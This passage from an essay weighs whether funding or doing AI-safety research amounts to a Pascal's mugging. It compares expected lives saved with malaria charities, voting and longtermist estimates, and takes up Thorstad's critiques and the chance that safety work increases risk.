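If one mathematician contributes a ten-thousandth of the larger reduction, their work lowers the risk by 1 in 10 million, which is worth 800 expected lives. The mathematician will almost certainly not affect whether humanity survives, but the expected benefit is large by ordinary standards. Suppose their contribution costs $1 million and a good malaria charity could save a life for $5,000. The charity would save 200 people with the same money, so the work on AI would save more expected lives if it lowered the risk by more than 1 in 40 million.

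This calculation counts only people now alive and gives each of them the same finite value. Very small reductions in risk therefore have little value, and a contribution that lowers the risk by one in a trillion is worth less than a hundredth of a life. A mugger can always offset a smaller probability by promising more, which isn't possible here because the number of people alive today is fixed.

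The weak point is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which Gowers presents as a hypothetical. Nobody has measured how much mathematical research reduces the risk from AI. If the whole effort reduced the risk by a thousandth of that figure, the mathematician's share would be worth 0.8 expected lives, and the malaria charity would be about 250 times better.

### The comparison with voting

Voters are in a similar position. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Nate Silver and the economist Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American's vote had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. In a few closely contested states, the chance was about 1 in 10 million, the same as the mathematician's. If the better candidate's victory would be worth $1,000 to each of 300 million Americans, a vote in one of those states would be worth an expected $30,000 to the country.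 Many people regard this as a sensible reason to vote, and few would call it a Pascal's mugging.

The comparison with voting shows that a tiny chance of making a difference isn't enough to make an action fanatical. But voters have better evidence about their influence than AI safety researchers do. They know how officials count votes, and they can use polls and past elections to estimate how close the result might be. Someone has to win, and enough extra votes would certainly change who does. A researcher may not know whether AI safety has a solution, whether their own approach could contribute to it, or whether any company would use the result.

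People who ignore tiny probabilities can also fail to carry out a project that all of them consider worthwhile. Under Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, a 10% risk of extinction counts, and so does a project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing it. But if the project has 10,000 contributors, each one's chance of making the difference is about 1 in 10 million, which is below the threshold. If they all ignore that chance, nobody contributes.

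In *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Kosonen considers three ways in which discounting small probabilities might undermine concern for the distant future: the risks of catastrophe might be small enough to ignore, very large future populations might be too improbable to count, or each person's chance of making a difference might be negligible. She argues that none succeeds. Against the third, she points out that if people each ignore their own tiny influence, they can together produce a result they all think is worse, so they have a reason to consider what they can do collectively.

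This is a good reply for a government or a large foundation, which can fund the whole project and so has the larger chance of making a difference, but it is less convincing for an individual. If the other 9,999 mathematicians have already decided what to do, one more can add only their own contribution. That contribution may be worth less than the average, because the group will probably pursue the most promising ideas first. The collective argument explains why it would be bad if everyone ignored small chances, but an individual still has to decide whether 1 in 10 million is too small to act on.

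### Adding future people

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill rely on much larger numbers in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. Strong longtermism is roughly the view that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those with the best effects on the far future. The paper's main estimate is that the future will contain 10^24 lives in expectation, and its most restricted estimate is 10^14.

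Greaves and MacAskill assume that there is at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe from AI this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. The spending would then lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. Each $100 would save 10^12 expected lives on the main estimate and 100 on the restricted estimate.

These figures make a small probability much more powerful, as the next table shows.

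| Reduction in the risk of extinction | Eight billion present lives | 10^14 future lives | 10^24 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 10^11 | 10^21 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 10 million | 10^17 |
| 1 in 10^15 | 0.000008 | 0.1 | 1 billion |

In the first two rows, present lives are enough to make the action worthwhile, and future lives only strengthen the case. In the last row, the conclusion depends almost entirely on how many people might live in the future. Between the second column and the fourth, a donor goes from having no reason to act to saving an expected billion people, although their chance of affecting anything is still one in a quadrillion. The Pascalian charge is justified in this row. Greaves and MacAskill list fanaticism among the weakest points in their own case, along with the difficulty of estimating how well a particular attempt to improve the future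 works.

The physicist Adrian Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, describes a dispute that shows both the value and the danger of such expected-value calculations. In 2000, physicists defended a collider by arguing that its chance of destroying the Earth was at most 2 in 100,000. Kent objected that this limit still allowed about 100,000 expected deaths, or very roughly 10^13 if future people are included. Even without future people, the expected deaths were a strong reason to ask for a better safety argument.

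Kent now applies similar reasoning to his own field. He estimates a 1% chance that a new kind of quantum measurement will lead to much more powerful computing in the medium term, which could transform AI. He thinks it would be safer for humans to make such a discovery before AI does. He says that even chances a thousand times smaller would justify the research, unless Pascal's mugging requires discounting the benefits heavily. As a safeguard, he proposes asking for a lower bound on the probability and an upper bound on the impact, then looking for other hypotheses with expected effects at least as large. The last step is especially useful because a huge expected effect is no reason to choose one speculative project over another if dozens of them have expected effects just as large.

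### Thorstad's smaller estimates

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* that the large estimates contain mistakes even if one accepts expected value and counts future people fully. He says the estimates often treat a reduction in risk over humanity's whole future as if people could achieve it now, ignore other dangers that would remain, and assume that the population will grow to fill the available space. The last assumption is far from certain, because birth rates have fallen as countries have become richer.

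The remaining dangers matter most. Thorstad uses a simple model in *High Risk, Low Reward*. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that the risk of extinction is r in every century. If humanity survives the present century, the expected value of that century and all later ones is

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + ... = v/r

If r is 20%, this is only five centuries' worth of value, because even if humanity avoids extinction now, it probably won't last much longer than that before another catastrophe ends it. The table applies the model to the mathematician who lowers this century's risk by 1 in 10 million, assuming 10 billion lives per century.

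| Risk in each later century | Expected lives if humanity survives this century | Expected lives saved by the mathematician |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 billion | 5,000 |
| 1% | 1 trillion | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10^16 | 1 billion |

In this model, if the danger is permanent, believing that the world is more dangerous doesn't make it more valuable to remove a given fraction of this century's risk. Suppose people can remove a tenth of it. If r is 20%, the risk falls by two percentage points and the future at stake is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v. If r is 2%, the risk falls by only 0.2 points, but the future at stake is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v.

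Defenders of the large estimates usually reply that humanity is in a temporary "time of perils", and that the risk will fall dramatically once people have learned to control dangerous technologies or have settled other planets. Thorstad doubts that there is enough evidence for such a large and lasting fall. His opponents can answer that they need only a modest chance of it. A 1% chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century adds 10^14 expected lives, about 2,000 times as many as in the first row of the table.

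A 1% chance isn't tiny, so this answer is not a Pascal's mugging. But almost all of the value then comes from a possibility that is probably false and that nobody can test, and estimates such as 10^24 require even more optimistic assumptions. Thorstad's argument weakens Gowers's calculation much less, because that calculation counts only people alive now.

### Making the risk worse

All these calculations assume that the action lowers the risk, but the action could also raise it. Safety research may make AI systems more useful and so speed up their development, and a campaign for regulation may provoke opposition or move the work to less careful developers.

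For example, people still disagree about whether Anthropic has made AI safer or intensified the race between AI companies, even though they can observe what it has done. Alexander reports that Dario Amodei, while working on safety at OpenAI in 2017, feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped to make them cooperate. Amodei now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought it was "gambling with our lives".

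Suppose the mathematician's work has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 10 million and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected number of lives saved falls from 800 to 80, fewer than the malaria charity would save with the same money. If the chances are reversed, the work causes 80 expected deaths. The case for acting therefore depends on evidence that an action is more likely to help than to harm, and this evidence is much better for some actions than for others. Testing a system for dangerous behaviour before release seems less likely to do harm than founding another company to build one.

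Even when someone can't tell which is more likely, the effects probably don't cancel out, because the chances are unlikely to be exactly equal, as with Pascal's mugger. How much this matters depends on how many lives are at stake. If the chances are 50.0001% and 49.9999%, the expected benefit is less than a hundredth of a life when only present people count, so the mathematician can reasonably ignore the difference and give to the malaria charity. If there are 10^24 future lives, the same difference gives an expected benefit of 200 billion lives, and the decision depends on an imbalance that no evidence could detect.
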